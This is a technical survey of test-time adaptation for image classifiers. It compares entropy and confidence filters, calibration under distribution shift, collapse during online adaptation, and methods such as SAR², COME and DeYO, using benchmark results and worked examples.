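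The extension, SAR², monitors the features, which are the numbers the network computes for an image just before the logits. During a collapse, these numbers became strongly correlated, and the average feature vector drifted towards one class. A classifier that favours no class should give every class equal probability for the average vector, so SAR² measures bias by how far the entropy of that prediction falls below ln C, the maximum for C classes.

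SAR² adds penalties for both symptoms, correlation and bias. It calculates them from a stored average feature vector for each predicted class, because a batch with only one image or one class would give misleading values. On the transformer, average accuracy over the three settings rose from 57.1% to 62.8% with the correlation penalty, 61.1% with the bias penalty and 64.4% with both.

The gain requires more computation. On the noise images with group normalisation, SAR's filter admitted 12,710 of 50,000 images and the method took 115 seconds. SAR² uses all the images for its penalties and took 226 seconds.

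A filter can slow the growth of a model's bias, but the inputs it admits still carry that bias into each update. Long streams show this limit more clearly. The researchers ran the group-normalised ResNet-50 through all 15 corruptions, with inputs sorted by class and no resets between corruptions. The unadapted network averaged 30.6% accuracy. SAR, EATA and Tent did worse, at 27.4%, 23.1% and 0.4%, while SAR² reached 49.3%. On the transformer, SAR reached 60.9%, against 29.9% without adaptation.

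In another experiment, the researchers reduced the bias before adaptation by taking six steps on the feature penalties alone. They then ran Tent with no filter on the noisy class-sorted stream. This preparation raised Tent's accuracy from 2.6% to 33.5%, about what SAR reached without it (33.7%), and raised SAR's accuracy to 38.4%. This fits the earlier evidence that the initial bias of the predictions strongly affects whether entropy minimisation works.

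### Cut-offs that follow the data

Several methods replace the fixed threshold with one that changes during the stream. The simplest is the batch-mean rule, which Lin, Lai and colleagues proposed in *Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (2023). It admits every input whose entropy is no higher than its batch's average. They compare entropy minimisation to clustering, where a few outliers can pull a cluster's centre away from its members, and treat uncertain inputs as the outliers.

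Their rule has no threshold to tune, but as with any relative cut-off, whether it admits an image depends on the rest of the batch. If a batch contains four images with entropies of 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5, the mean is 4.75 and the rule admits two images that EATA would reject. If the entropies are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, it rejects the last, which EATA would admit. Adding only this rule to Tent changed accuracy by +1.0 points on ImageNet-C, +0.3 on CIFAR-10-C and −1.0 on CIFAR-100-C.

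Lin and colleagues also ran EATA without its penalty, and their results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. EATA's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 38.5%, below Tent's 41.8%. On reduced contrast it fell to 2.8%, whereas Niu and colleagues had reported 45.0%. Lin and colleagues used batches of 100 images instead of 64, and other settings may have differed too. The gains from a fixed cut-off do not seem to carry over automatically from one implementation to another.

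*Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation via Dynamic Sample Selection* (Wang, Hong and colleagues) introduces DSS, which applies a moving threshold to confidence. DSS builds on CoTTA, in which an averaged teacher network supplies pseudo-labels for a student. The threshold is a running average of the teacher's confidence, so it falls when a new corruption makes the model less confident. DSS then lowers the threshold for some classes, based on how each class's score compares with the highest class score. A class's score is the sum of the confidences of the inputs predicted to be in that class, divided by the batch size.

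Suppose the teacher labels eight of ten images "geyser" with a confidence of 0.9 and two "bridge" with 0.5. The class scores are 0.72 and 0.10. If the running average equals the batch's mean confidence of 0.82, the threshold is 0.82 for "geyser" and about 0.11 for "bridge", so both bridge images pass easily. The rule keeps rarely predicted classes in the update, which should work against collapse, but it does so by accepting doubtful labels for them.

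DSS also uses the images it rejects. For every image, it trains the student to lower the probability of classes to which the teacher gives less than 5%. This can work on rejected images because a model that is unsure whether an image shows a bridge or a pier may still be right that it does not show a cat.

Wang and colleagues compared their moving threshold with a fixed confidence threshold of 0.2. On CIFAR-100-C, the error was 32.5% for CoTTA, 32.4% with the fixed threshold and 31.8% with the moving one. On ImageNet-C, the errors were 66.8%, 67.8% and 66.0%, in the same order. When they also trained on sharpened pseudo-labels for the admitted images, the error on ImageNet-C was 77.4% with the fixed threshold and 64.8% with the moving one. Testing several fixed values would make the comparison more convincing, because 0.2 may be a poor choice for 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10-C, where the teacher's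 average confidence was above 90%, the whole method improved on CoTTA by only 0.2 points.

*POEM* (Yi, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applies EATA's fixed cut-off more than once to each batch, because an input's entropy may start slightly above the cut-off and fall slightly below it after the model has learned from the rest of the batch. POEM updates on the admitted inputs, then classifies the same batch again and selects afresh. It repeats this until the selection stops changing or it reaches a set number of rounds. One extra round gave most of the benefit.

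Yi and colleagues found that inputs whose entropy fell below the threshold during adaptation had clearly more accurate pseudo-labels than other inputs in the same range of entropy. They made this comparison because entropy minimisation lowers entropy by design, so an input could cross the threshold without its label becoming any more reliable. The group that crossed is small, though, which limits how much it can add.

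They also gave existing methods the same number of updates per batch, so that extra training could not explain the result. Recovering the crossing inputs then raised average accuracy on four corruptions by 1.5 points for Tent, 1.2 for SAR and 0.6 for EATA. The full version of POEM adds a second, adaptable copy of the network's upper layers and averages its output with that of the frozen original. It still collapsed in one familiar case, fog with single-image batches, where the group-normalised ResNet-50 got 1.5% right, compared with 33.6% without adaptation.

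POEM's accuracy depended less on the cut-off than that of other methods. Yi and colleagues saw EATA's accuracy drop sharply when they set the factor above 0.8. They attribute the drop to EATA giving higher weights to high-entropy inputs, but its formula gives those inputs lower weights. A more likely cause is that every update becomes far too large, because a factor of 0.8 raises the weight of a fully certain input to about 250.

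### Choosing a cut-off without labels

Niu and colleagues chose the factor of 0.4 by using labels to measure the error of each candidate value on Gaussian noise, one of the 15 corruptions on which they then reported results. SAR, SAR² and POEM reused this value for ImageNet. Results on the other 14 corruptions give some evidence that the value generalises, but all 15 are computer-generated changes to the same pictures.

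In *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation*, Mounsaveng, Chiaroni and colleagues (2023) chose their settings on four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) and reported results on the usual 15. They varied the factor using a plain filter without weights, so their sweep does not mix its effect with that of step size, as EATA's does. Tuning the factor raised accuracy considerably on every network, but the best value changed with the network and the batch size. For batches of 16 images or fewer, it was lower than the 0.4 or 0.5 recommended for batches of 64.

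A factor that looks generous can still exclude most images. With group normalisation and Gaussian noise at level 5, a factor of 0.4 admitted about 26% of them. The filter also added less when combined with other remedies. Mounsaveng and colleagues first combined Tent with a softmax temperature of 1.2 and extra weight for inputs from rarely predicted classes. With batches of 16, adding the entropy filter then gained 0.15 points on the group-normalised ResNet-50, 0.5 on the transformer and 1.0 on a ResNet-50 with a modified batch normalisation. Such small gains are one reason to doubt how much the choice of inputs matters.

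The maker of the roadside camera could follow the same procedure before shipping it. It has labelled photographs, so it can add artificial fog, rain and noise, run the adaptation on the resulting images, and keep the cut-off that works best on average. It should use the batch size and image order that it expects on the road, since both affect the result. Real fog may still affect the network differently from artificial fog.

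Once the camera is in use, the average entropy of its predictions can't show which cut-off is right, because SAR uses a very low average as a sign of collapse. The feature measures in SAR² might give a better warning of collapse, since the bias measure grew faster than usual in its early stages. A camera could run two cut-offs side by side and drop the one that makes the bias grow faster. Niu and colleagues use these measures as penalties, not to choose a cut-off. At best, this test would rule out settings that cause collapse, but it would not show which of two stable settings is more accurate.

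Moving thresholds replace the choice of a fixed cut-off with other choices. DSS needs a rate for its running average and a sharpening value for its pseudo-labels, and its error on ImageNet-C ranged from 64.6% to 74.8% when only the sharpening value changed. The batch-mean rule sets its own cut-off, but nobody can tell without labels whether a stream resembles ImageNet-C, where the rule helped, or CIFAR-100-C, where it made results worse.

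A few labels from the stream would give a direct but rough check. With 100 labelled images and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gains from adjusting a working filter. Comparing two cut-offs on the same 100 images reduces this error somewhat, because many images will get the same answer under both. The 100 labels would be enough to detect a collapse, but probably not to choose between factors of 0.35 and 0.40.

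## Why does overconfidence make a fixed threshold fail?

A fixed threshold works only as long as a given score keeps corresponding to the same accuracy. If predictions made with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time, a filter that admits them lets in one wrong label in 20. If a new kind of fog lowers the accuracy of these predictions to 70% while their confidence stays at 95%, the same filter lets in six wrong labels in 20.

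### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy, and overconfidence means that confidence is the higher of the two. The usual measure of the mismatch, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence. It takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, then averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

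where bin m holds n_m of the N predictions. Suppose the roadside camera classifies 100 foggy pictures.

| Confidence bin | Pictures | Mean confidence | Classified correctly | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.97 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.17 = 0.085 |

The ECE is 0.13, which equals the difference between the mean confidence (0.81) and the accuracy (0.68) because no bin is underconfident. A confidence threshold of 0.9 admits the 50 pictures in the last row. Their confidence implies one or two mistakes, but the model makes ten.

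ECE is a limited guide to filtering. Computing it requires labels, so the camera cannot monitor its own ECE on the road. ECE also does not measure whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the model gave all 100 pictures a confidence of 0.68, the ECE would be 0, but no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Overconfidence from the shift

Part of the miscalibration exists before any update. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, ran a fixed model through the 15 standard corruptions one after another. The expected calibration error (ECE) was about 20% on both the first and the last 1,000 images, but it varied widely in between. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin were also quite different for the first and last images. A correction fitted to one part of the stream would therefore not suit another.

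They also measured how calibration error changes with corruption severity while Tent is running, separately for right and wrong predictions. Right predictions have an accuracy of 1, so their error is 1 minus their mean confidence. Wrong predictions have an accuracy of 0, so their error is their mean confidence. Both errors rose with severity, so right predictions became less confident and wrong ones more confident. As the two groups' confidences get closer, every threshold separates them less well, including one chosen with hindsight.

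### Overconfidence from the updates

Adaptation also adds overconfidence, because entropy minimisation keeps raising the predicted probability of the top class until it reaches 1. Nam and colleagues found that Tent roughly tripled the calibration error between the start and end of the stream on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise. The error rose steadily even though the corruption never changed.

ECE could also rise because accuracy falls. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, separated the effects of accuracy and confidence with CLIP on ImageNet-A. They looked only at photographs whose predicted class stayed the same after adaptation, so accuracy on these could not change.

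| Method | Photographs with an unchanged class | Rise in confidence (points) | Rise in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 82.9% | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| TPS | 65.9% | 29.7 | 20.3 |
| TDA | 89.9% | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| DPE | 61.2% | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Overconfidence also affects TDA, which, unlike TPT and TPS, does not minimise entropy but uses stored features and pseudo-labels from earlier photographs to adjust later predictions. It can also grow while accuracy improves. Across four natural variants of ImageNet, TPS raised CLIP's average accuracy from 57.2% to 63.2%, but its ECE rose from 5.0% to 28.5%. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) shows that entropy minimisation lowers the entropy of right and wrong predictions alike, whereas a threshold would benefit if only the right ones became more certain.

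Higher confidence sometimes improves calibration. CLIP starts out underconfident on Caltech101, a set of everyday object pictures, and DPE reduced its ECE there from 5.1% to 1.7%.

Jiang and colleagues correct the predictions after adaptation. They also run each input through the original model, and if adaptation has lowered the entropy, they raise the softmax temperature until the entropy returns to its original value. Otherwise they leave the prediction unchanged. Raising the temperature doesn't change the predicted class. The correction reduced the average ECE of TPS from 28.5% to 8.2%, but on Caltech101 it undid DPE's improvement in calibration, raising the ECE back to 5.4%.

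The correction could also help a filter. It sets the entropy of each prediction to the larger of the original and adapted models' values, so an entropy cut-off would never admit an input that the original model would have rejected. Jiang and colleagues corrected only final predictions and did not try this. Filtering this way would require a second forward pass per picture, and it would not reduce overconfidence that the original model already shows under the shift.

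### How the loop runs

The spread-out 60% prediction in the table of EATA's weights had an entropy of 3.44, so the cut-off of 2.76 rejected it. Suppose the picture shows a foggy bridge and the model predicts "geyser". If updates on other pictures happen to scale up this picture's logits by 10%, its confidence rises to 76% and its entropy falls to 2.23. The picture now passes with a weight of 1.7, although the prediction is still wrong. Scaling the logits up by 6% would have been enough. The picture's gradient then pushes the model further towards "geyser" in the next update, which raises confidence again and brings more wrong predictions below the cut-off.

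The loop is harmless, and even useful, while most of the newly admitted predictions are right, and POEM gains accuracy by learning from inputs that cross the threshold in this way. The loop becomes harmful when most of the new predictions are wrong, but the score can't be used to detect this because confidence rises either way.

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *COME*, tracked this process for Tent and SAR on a vision transformer, using ImageNet-C snow at severity 5. The models' uncertainty fell quickly. Their accuracy and the ability of their confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones both rose briefly, then dropped until the models collapsed. SAR's entropy filter did not prevent the collapse. The timing fits the loop but does not prove that newly admitted errors caused the collapse, since a collapsing model produces confident predictions anyway.

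A relative cut-off would stop the number of admitted inputs from growing, but the model would still train on any errors among the highest-ranked inputs.

### Judging a prediction by its stability

Nam and colleagues propose replacing softmax confidence with a different estimate of correctness, called SICL. It assumes that a picture's class should not depend on its style, such as its contrast or colour cast. If a prediction changes when only the style does, it is probably unreliable.

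The method represents an input's style by the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the output of the network's first layer. It makes 20 variants by adding random noise to these statistics while leaving the normalised pattern unchanged, then runs each variant through the rest of the network. The share of variants that keep the original class is the first estimate of confidence.

This estimate fails on a collapsed model, which would answer "geyser" for every variant and so score 1. SICL therefore also alters the image's content, measures how often the predicted class stays the same, and multiplies the first estimate by 1 minus that share. If the model keeps the "geyser" label after 11 of 20 style changes and 2 of 20 content changes, the confidence is 0.55 × 0.9, or about 0.50. For the collapsed model it is 1 × 0 = 0. The correction also lowers confidence on an easy picture whose predicted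 class stays the same after some damage to its content.

The table compares the average ECE of SICL, a fixed temperature fitted on labelled familiar images, and PseudoCal, which fits its temperature on artificial data made by mixing test images. Each average is over 12 combinations of network and adaptation method.

| ECE (%) | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One corruption at a time* | | | |
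| Fixed temperature | 21.9 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| PseudoCal | 13.9 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| SICL | 7.7 | 6.8 | 10.7 |
| *Changing corruptions* | | | |
| Fixed temperature | 18.3 | 44.4 | 15.4 |
| PseudoCal | 15.4 | 19.5 | 10.9 |
| SICL | 7.1 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

SICL had the lowest error in 63 of 72 settings and also beat Monte Carlo dropout on average. The fixed temperature did worst on CIFAR-100-C with changing corruptions, where both the data and the model move away from the conditions the temperature was fitted to. Some published figures are identical where they should differ. With one corruption at a time, for instance, SICL's two transformer results are 8.4 and 8.7 on both CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. That looks like a copying error, so the averages are probably only approximate, but SICL's advantage over the other methods is too large for a few misplaced numbers to explain.

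Better calibration helped selection much less than you might expect from these figures. When Nam and colleagues put SICL's estimate into SoTTA's confidence filter and ran it on CIFAR-10-C with handwritten digits mixed into the stream, average accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.4%. The method also needs considerable extra computation, because it sends 20 style variants and the disturbed-content variants through nearly the whole network, though five variants were enough to keep the ECE below 10% on CIFAR-100-C.

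### Drifting confidence and the CIFAR-100-C collapse

Lee and colleagues plotted average confidence during online adaptation and found that it also changed over time and between datasets, so the same threshold can be strict at one moment and lax at the next. Nam and colleagues list a different SoTTA confidence threshold for each dataset, with 0.99 for CIFAR-10-C, 0.66 for CIFAR-100-C and 0.33 for ImageNet-C. Lee and colleagues also tried fixed thresholds from 0.8 to 0.99 on an unlabelled continual CIFAR-10-C stream. All of them gave worse and less stable results than a rule that admits an input when the ordinary prediction and the dropout prediction agree.

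Lee and colleagues' most dramatic figures come from CIFAR-100-C, where a ResNet-18 was tested on the 15 corruptions in sequence at severity 5 without a reset. These figures should be read with caution, because Lee and colleagues altered the existing methods for a fair comparison with their own. The altered versions also received yes/no feedback on three randomly chosen predictions in each batch of 64, through two extra loss terms. The original versions appear in the paper's appendix.

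| Average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C (%) | With random feedback | Original method |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 33.18 |
| Batch statistics only | – | 53.66 |
| Tent | 20.89 | 18.57 |
| EATA | 2.24 | 2.46 |
| SoTTA | 27.96 | 59.85 |
| SAR | 60.70 | 60.65 |

SoTTA did poorly with the extra losses but better than batch statistics without them, and its confidence filter was the same in both versions. EATA and Tent failed in both.

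Tent declined as the loop predicts. In its original form, it beat batch statistics on the first three corruptions, with 49.7% accuracy against 39.2% on the first. It fell behind on the fourth, and on the last it got 2.4% right, compared with 45.2% for batch statistics. EATA's failure looks different because it got only 10.4% right on the first corruption and 2.9% on the second, which left little time for errors to build up across the stream.

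Lee and colleagues blame the fixed filters of EATA, SAR and SoTTA for those methods' weaker results. The table supports a narrower claim, because SAR uses the same entropy cut-off as EATA but did seven points better than batch statistics. The cut-off alone therefore cannot explain EATA's score of 2.46%.

EATA was also stable over a long stream in its original paper. Niu and colleagues ran it through all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 5 without resetting the weights, and its average error was 52.0%, compared with 52.2% when they reset the weights before each corruption. The run without resets included the penalty for moving important parameters, which may explain much of this stability. In experiments by Lee and colleagues on Tiny-ImageNet-C, a 200-class benchmark, the original EATA reached 39.0% accuracy, compared with 36.3% for batch statistics and 7.9% for Tent.

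Step size may explain the difference. Nam and colleagues also ran EATA on CIFAR-100-C, with a learning rate of 0.005, the value its developers had used for CIFAR-10. SAR's learning rate was 0.00025 on the same networks. EATA's weights also multiply the gradient by up to 6.3 with 100 classes, compared with 2.5 with ten. EATA's penalty had a multiplier of 1, compared with 2,000 on ImageNet-C. With these settings, EATA classified 33.1% of images correctly on single corruptions with a ResNet-50, and SAR classified 54.2% correctly. If Lee and colleagues used similar settings, the 2.46% may be due to overly large updates at least as much as to a badly placed threshold.

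### Changing the objective instead of the filter

COME instead changes the entropy objective so that it no longer rewards unlimited confidence. In their survey, Niu and colleagues classify such changes separately from methods that gate updates by confidence, and consider them most useful where plain entropy minimisation risks collapse.

COME adds an "I do not know" option to the model's C classes. It sums the exponentials of the logits to get S, then gives class k the share (exp(z_k) − 1)/S and "I do not know" the remaining C/S. Negative logits count as 0, so that no share is negative. For the foggy bridge in the first section, with logits of 2 for "geyser", 1 for "bridge" and 0 for "ship", S is 11.1. The shares are 0.575, 0.155 and 0, which leaves 0.270 for "I do not know". S is the exponential of minus the energy, so an unfamiliar input with high energy gets a large "I do not know" share.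 The update minimises the entropy of all the shares, including "I do not know", so it can lower the entropy by moving weight to that option instead of to a class.

For most inputs, though, the largest share already belongs to a class, and minimising the entropy makes it larger, as it would for "geyser" here. COME therefore also restricts how the logits can move. It treats the length of the logit vector (the square root of the sum of the squared logits) as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the gradient can turn the vector but doesn't push it to grow longer. The bridge's vector has a length of 2.24, and no vector of that length gives any of the three classes a softmax probability above 0.89, whereas plain entropy minimisation would push "geyser" towards 1. In practice the limit is not exact, because updates for other inputs change the shared layers and can alter the length.

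Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that confidence has an upper limit for each input, which is lower when the original model was less certain. One step of the proof uses ln S in place of S, which gives a limit of almost 1 for 1,000 classes. Keeping S gives a more useful limit of 1 − u(C − 1)/C, where C is the number of classes and u is the smallest "I do not know" share that the update allows. The confidence of an ImageNet input held at a share of 0.27 could then never exceed about 0.73.

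Restricting the length provides most of the gain in average accuracy. On a vision transformer at severity 5, Tent averaged 52.8% accuracy over the 15 corruptions and 10.6% on the worst one. Adding only the "I do not know" option changed almost nothing (52.7% and 10.4%). Restricting only the length raised the average to 60.9% and the worst case to 25.5%. Using both gave 61.2% and 51.7%, so adding the option to the length restriction mainly improves the worst case.

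The table compares both objectives on the transformer, with and without a reset between corruptions, to check whether a conservative objective removes the need to filter.

| Average accuracy (%) | Entropy, with resets | COME, with resets | Entropy, no resets | COME, no resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent (no filter) | 52.8 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 63.2 |
| EATA | 62.1 | 64.5 | 65.2 | 66.3 |
| SAR | 54.2 | 64.2 | 30.4 | 65.1 |

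The unadapted transformer averaged 39.8%. With resets, EATA's advantage over Tent shrank from 9.3 points under plain entropy to 3.3 under COME, so COME provides most of the filter's benefit. Tent with COME was still slightly less accurate than EATA with plain entropy. EATA's other parts may account for some of the remaining 3 points. COME adds almost no running time, as Tent took 130 seconds with it and 129 without it for 50,000 images.

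The run without resets gives the strongest reason to change the objective. SAR with plain entropy fell to 26.5% on frost and 0.1% on fog, although its filter was active throughout. Its recovery step, which Zhang and colleagues had switched off for this experiment, would probably have limited the damage. With COME, SAR did not collapse. EATA did not collapse under either objective. The reverse happened on CIFAR-100-C, where EATA failed and SAR did not. The cut-off was the same in all of these runs, so whether it is safe depends heavily on the rest of the update.

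COME is also sensitive to its own settings. On Gaussian noise, giving the "I do not know" term 80 times its normal weight raised accuracy from 53.9% to 56.2%, but accuracy fell to 10.6% at 150 times. Halving the length of the logits reduced accuracy to 38.5%, compared with 52.6% for plain Tent. The default values worked across all the corruptions, so users need not tune them, but a user whose camera has no labels could not safely search for better ones.

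A more basic limit, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, is that COME ties the model's uncertainty to that of the original model, so it may help less if the original is already overconfident. COME restrains only the confidence that updates add, so any overconfidence caused by the shift remains. For example, the group-normalised ResNet-50 classified a quarter of foggy pictures as "geyser" before its first update. Where those predictions were already confident, COME would do little to lower their confidence, and an entropy filter would still admit them.

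## Can a confident prediction rest on the wrong evidence?

A network can be confident because of something other than the object in the picture, such as the background. The Waterbirds dataset makes this easy to study because the background matches the bird type in 95% of its training images. A network that relies on the background can be very confident when it misclassifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. Bird type and background give four groups, and *HSFM* (2026) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy on any of them.

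*Entropy is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) tested whether low entropy reliably identifies inputs that are safe to adapt on. The researchers took the group of bird images on which their network did worst and divided it into quarters by entropy. The quarter with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy, so an entropy filter would have favoured the images the network was most likely to get wrong. They also mapped which image regions most influenced some very confident predictions. The maps highlighted mainly the bird when the prediction was right, and more of the background when it was wrong.

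They also measured how well entropy ranks this group's images. They accepted images one by one, starting with the lowest entropy, and recorded the error rate among those accepted so far. These error rates averaged 56.3% over the whole group. Accepting the images in random order would give roughly the group's overall error, which was 35% before adaptation. If the researchers used the unadapted network, entropy ranked the images worse than chance.

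### Why a confident input can do harm

Entropy minimisation links every feature in a picture to the predicted class, even features that don't belong to that class. For example, if a waterbird stands on land and the network predicts "landbird", the update strengthens the link between land and "landbird" and starts to link the waterbird's shape to "landbird" too.

The paper makes this precise for a linear classifier with two classes. Such a classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the products to get one logit. A positive logit means class +1 and a negative one class −1. Let v be the list of feature values, ŷ the predicted class, and μ₊ and μ₋ the average feature values of the two classes in the test data. One step of entropy minimisation changes the weights by a positive multiple of ŷv. The gap between the two classes' average logits therefore changes by a positive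 multiple of ŷ v·(μ₊ − μ₋). The researchers call an input harmful if

ŷ v·(μ₊ − μ₋) < 0,

because learning from it moves the two classes closer together.

The table applies this to a waterbird on land, with waterbirds as class +1. The weights are typical of a classifier that relies mostly on the background. The test set mixes the backgrounds evenly, so the two classes have the same average for water and for land.

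| Feature | Value in the picture | Weight | Contribution to the logit | Waterbird average minus landbird average | Value × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird shape | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Landbird shape | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.06 |
| Water | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Land | 1 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | −4.4 | | 0.48 |

A logit of −4.4 gives "landbird" a probability of 0.988. The entropy is 0.07, far below EATA's cut-off of 0.28 for two classes, so the picture passes the filter. But ŷ is −1, so the condition gives −0.48 and the picture is harmful. A step with a learning rate of 1 lowers the weight of waterbird shape from 2 to 1.95 and the weight of land from −6 to −6.05. The model will then give the next waterbird on land a slightly higher probability of being a landbird.

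The proof covers one step on a linear classifier with two classes, whereas the methods used in practice change the scales and shifts inside a deep network. A smaller gap between average logits does not always mean lower accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the spread of the logits. Nobody can compute the condition in practice, because the two class averages require the true labels.

The researchers simplify the condition for very confident predictions by ignoring features that count against the predicted class. In the example, this removes the waterbird's shape, the only feature that makes the condition negative, so the picture no longer counts as harmful. The simplified argument holds only if some feature points to the wrong class more often than not in the test data. Backgrounds in Waterbirds do not do this, but colours in ColoredMNIST do. ColoredMNIST contains handwritten digits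 in two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, printed in green or red. The colour matches the class in 80% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images.

### Shuffling the patches

The paper's remedy is a method called DeYO, short for "Destroy Your Object". It cuts the picture into a 4 × 4 grid, shuffles the pieces and classifies the result. Shuffling breaks up the object's outline but keeps the colours and textures within each piece. DeYO then calculates the pseudo-label probability difference (PLPD), which is the predicted class's probability for the original picture minus its probability for the shuffled one. A large drop suggests that the prediction relied on the object's shape.

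DeYO admits an input if its entropy H is below 0.5 ln C and its PLPD is above a threshold. The PLPD threshold was 0.5 for Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST, 0.3 for ordinary ImageNet-C streams and 0.2 for harder ones. DeYO weights each admitted input by exp(0.4 ln C − H) + exp(PLPD), so lower entropy and higher PLPD both increase the weight.

The next table shows how DeYO would treat three Waterbirds pictures, with made-up probabilities. The network predicts "landbird" for all three.

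| Picture | Probability of "landbird" | After shuffling | PLPD | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | Reject |
| Landbird on land | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 | Reject |
| Landbird on water | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | Admit, with a weight of 3.1 |

The waterbird on land keeps its wrong label after shuffling because the land is still there, so DeYO rejects it. It also rejects the correctly labelled landbird on land, because the background alone produces the same label. With two classes, PLPD can exceed 0.5 only if shuffling flips the prediction, so DeYO learns mainly from birds on mismatched backgrounds, which were rare in training. That probably explains much of its effect on the worst group. Because this requirement lets few pictures pass, the researchers multiplied the learning rate by five on Waterbirds to compensate.

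Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depended heavily on how the picture was altered. It was 74.2% with patch shuffling, 73.6% with the centre of the picture covered, and 65.4% with individual pixels shuffled, which destroys the background too. In a separate run with AugMix, a set of mild changes, it was 60.8%. AugMix cannot test whether the prediction depended on the object, because it leaves the object intact.

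### What DeYO gains

The table shows the main results on the two benchmarks with misleading features.

| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.16 | 64.90 | 63.40 | 20.05 |
| Tent | 82.95 | 54.14 | 57.06 | 9.80 |
| EATA | 82.38 | 52.38 | 60.81 | 17.98 |
| SAR | 82.60 | 53.41 | 58.37 | 12.36 |
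| DeYO | 87.42 | 73.92 | 78.24 | 67.39 |

On Waterbirds, Tent, EATA and SAR each lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points, while average accuracy barely changed. The entropy filters in EATA and SAR did not protect the worst group, which did slightly worse than with Tent. On ColoredMNIST, only DeYO did better than guessing on the worst group.

The entropy half of DeYO's filter hurts on these benchmarks. The researchers switched it off for ColoredMNIST, and on Waterbirds, removing it raised accuracy from 73.1% to 76.0% in a test of the method's parts. The paper labels these figures as averages, but they match its worst-group results. An entropy cut-off of 0.5 ln 2 requires about 0.89 confidence, so it excludes any landbird on water that the network classifies correctly but with less confidence.

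On Waterbirds, DeYO still falls well short of Group DRO, which uses labels for the four groups during training and reaches 91.4% on the worst group, according to *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025). Without any labels, DeYO closes about a third of the gap between the unadapted network and Group DRO. Part of the remaining gap may come from the network's final layer, which DeYO leaves unchanged. *HSFM* argues that such failures often come from the final decision rule, not from a lack of useful features.

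*Entropy is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* applied the shuffling filter during the original training as well, in the last 150 of 200 rounds, and this raised worst-group accuracy after DeYO from 74.2% to 77.7%.

On ordinary ImageNet-C streams at severity 5, where no background or colour systematically misleads the network, DeYO had only a small advantage over EATA, averaging 48.6% accuracy against 47.8%. Before any adaptation, 6,392 of 50,000 pictures with Gaussian noise passed the entropy filter, and 4,966 of those also passed the shuffling test. Just over half of the labels that the test kept were still wrong, but 49.1% were right, compared with 33.5% for the pictures that failed it.

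Weighting inputs also contributed more to the gain than choosing them did. The two filters together, without weights, raised Tent's average from 43.1% to 44.7%, while the weights alone raised it to 47.1%. As with EATA, the weights make the steps larger, so step size may explain part of that difference.

DeYO's lead was much bigger in the harder streams, but less dependable. On class-sorted streams, it averaged 43.9% on a group-normalised ResNet-50, against 36.3% for SAR, and 62.3% on a vision transformer, against 54.8%. But its accuracy on fog with the ResNet-50 was 39.7% plus or minus 27.4 points across runs. With single-image batches, it was 20.7% plus or minus 26.8, below the 33.6% of the unadapted network. Spreads this large suggest that some runs worked and others collapsed. The shuffling test does not reliably catch false "geyser" predictions, although one might expect it to, since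 haze looks much the same after shuffling.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of DeYO on zoom blur with single-image batches, in which only the random seed changed. The final entropies were almost identical, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy was one of the two least accurate. Low entropy therefore does not reliably identify good adapted models, just as it does not reliably identify good inputs on Waterbirds.

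Their remedy is to adapt several copies of the normalisation parameters and average the predictions. With three copies, each using a different optimiser, accuracy on zoom blur rose from 38.4% to 55.9%. Adding a penalty that makes the copies respond to different parts of the input raised it to 56.9%, so simple averaging provided nearly all the gain on this corruption.

### Testing style as well as shape

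A prediction with a large PLPD depends on how the parts of the image are arranged, but it may still be wrong. If a cartoon horse has an outline like a dog's, the network may predict "dog" because of the shape, and shuffling the image will lower that probability too. A correct prediction based on a local detail, such as fur, may change little after shuffling and so fail the test.

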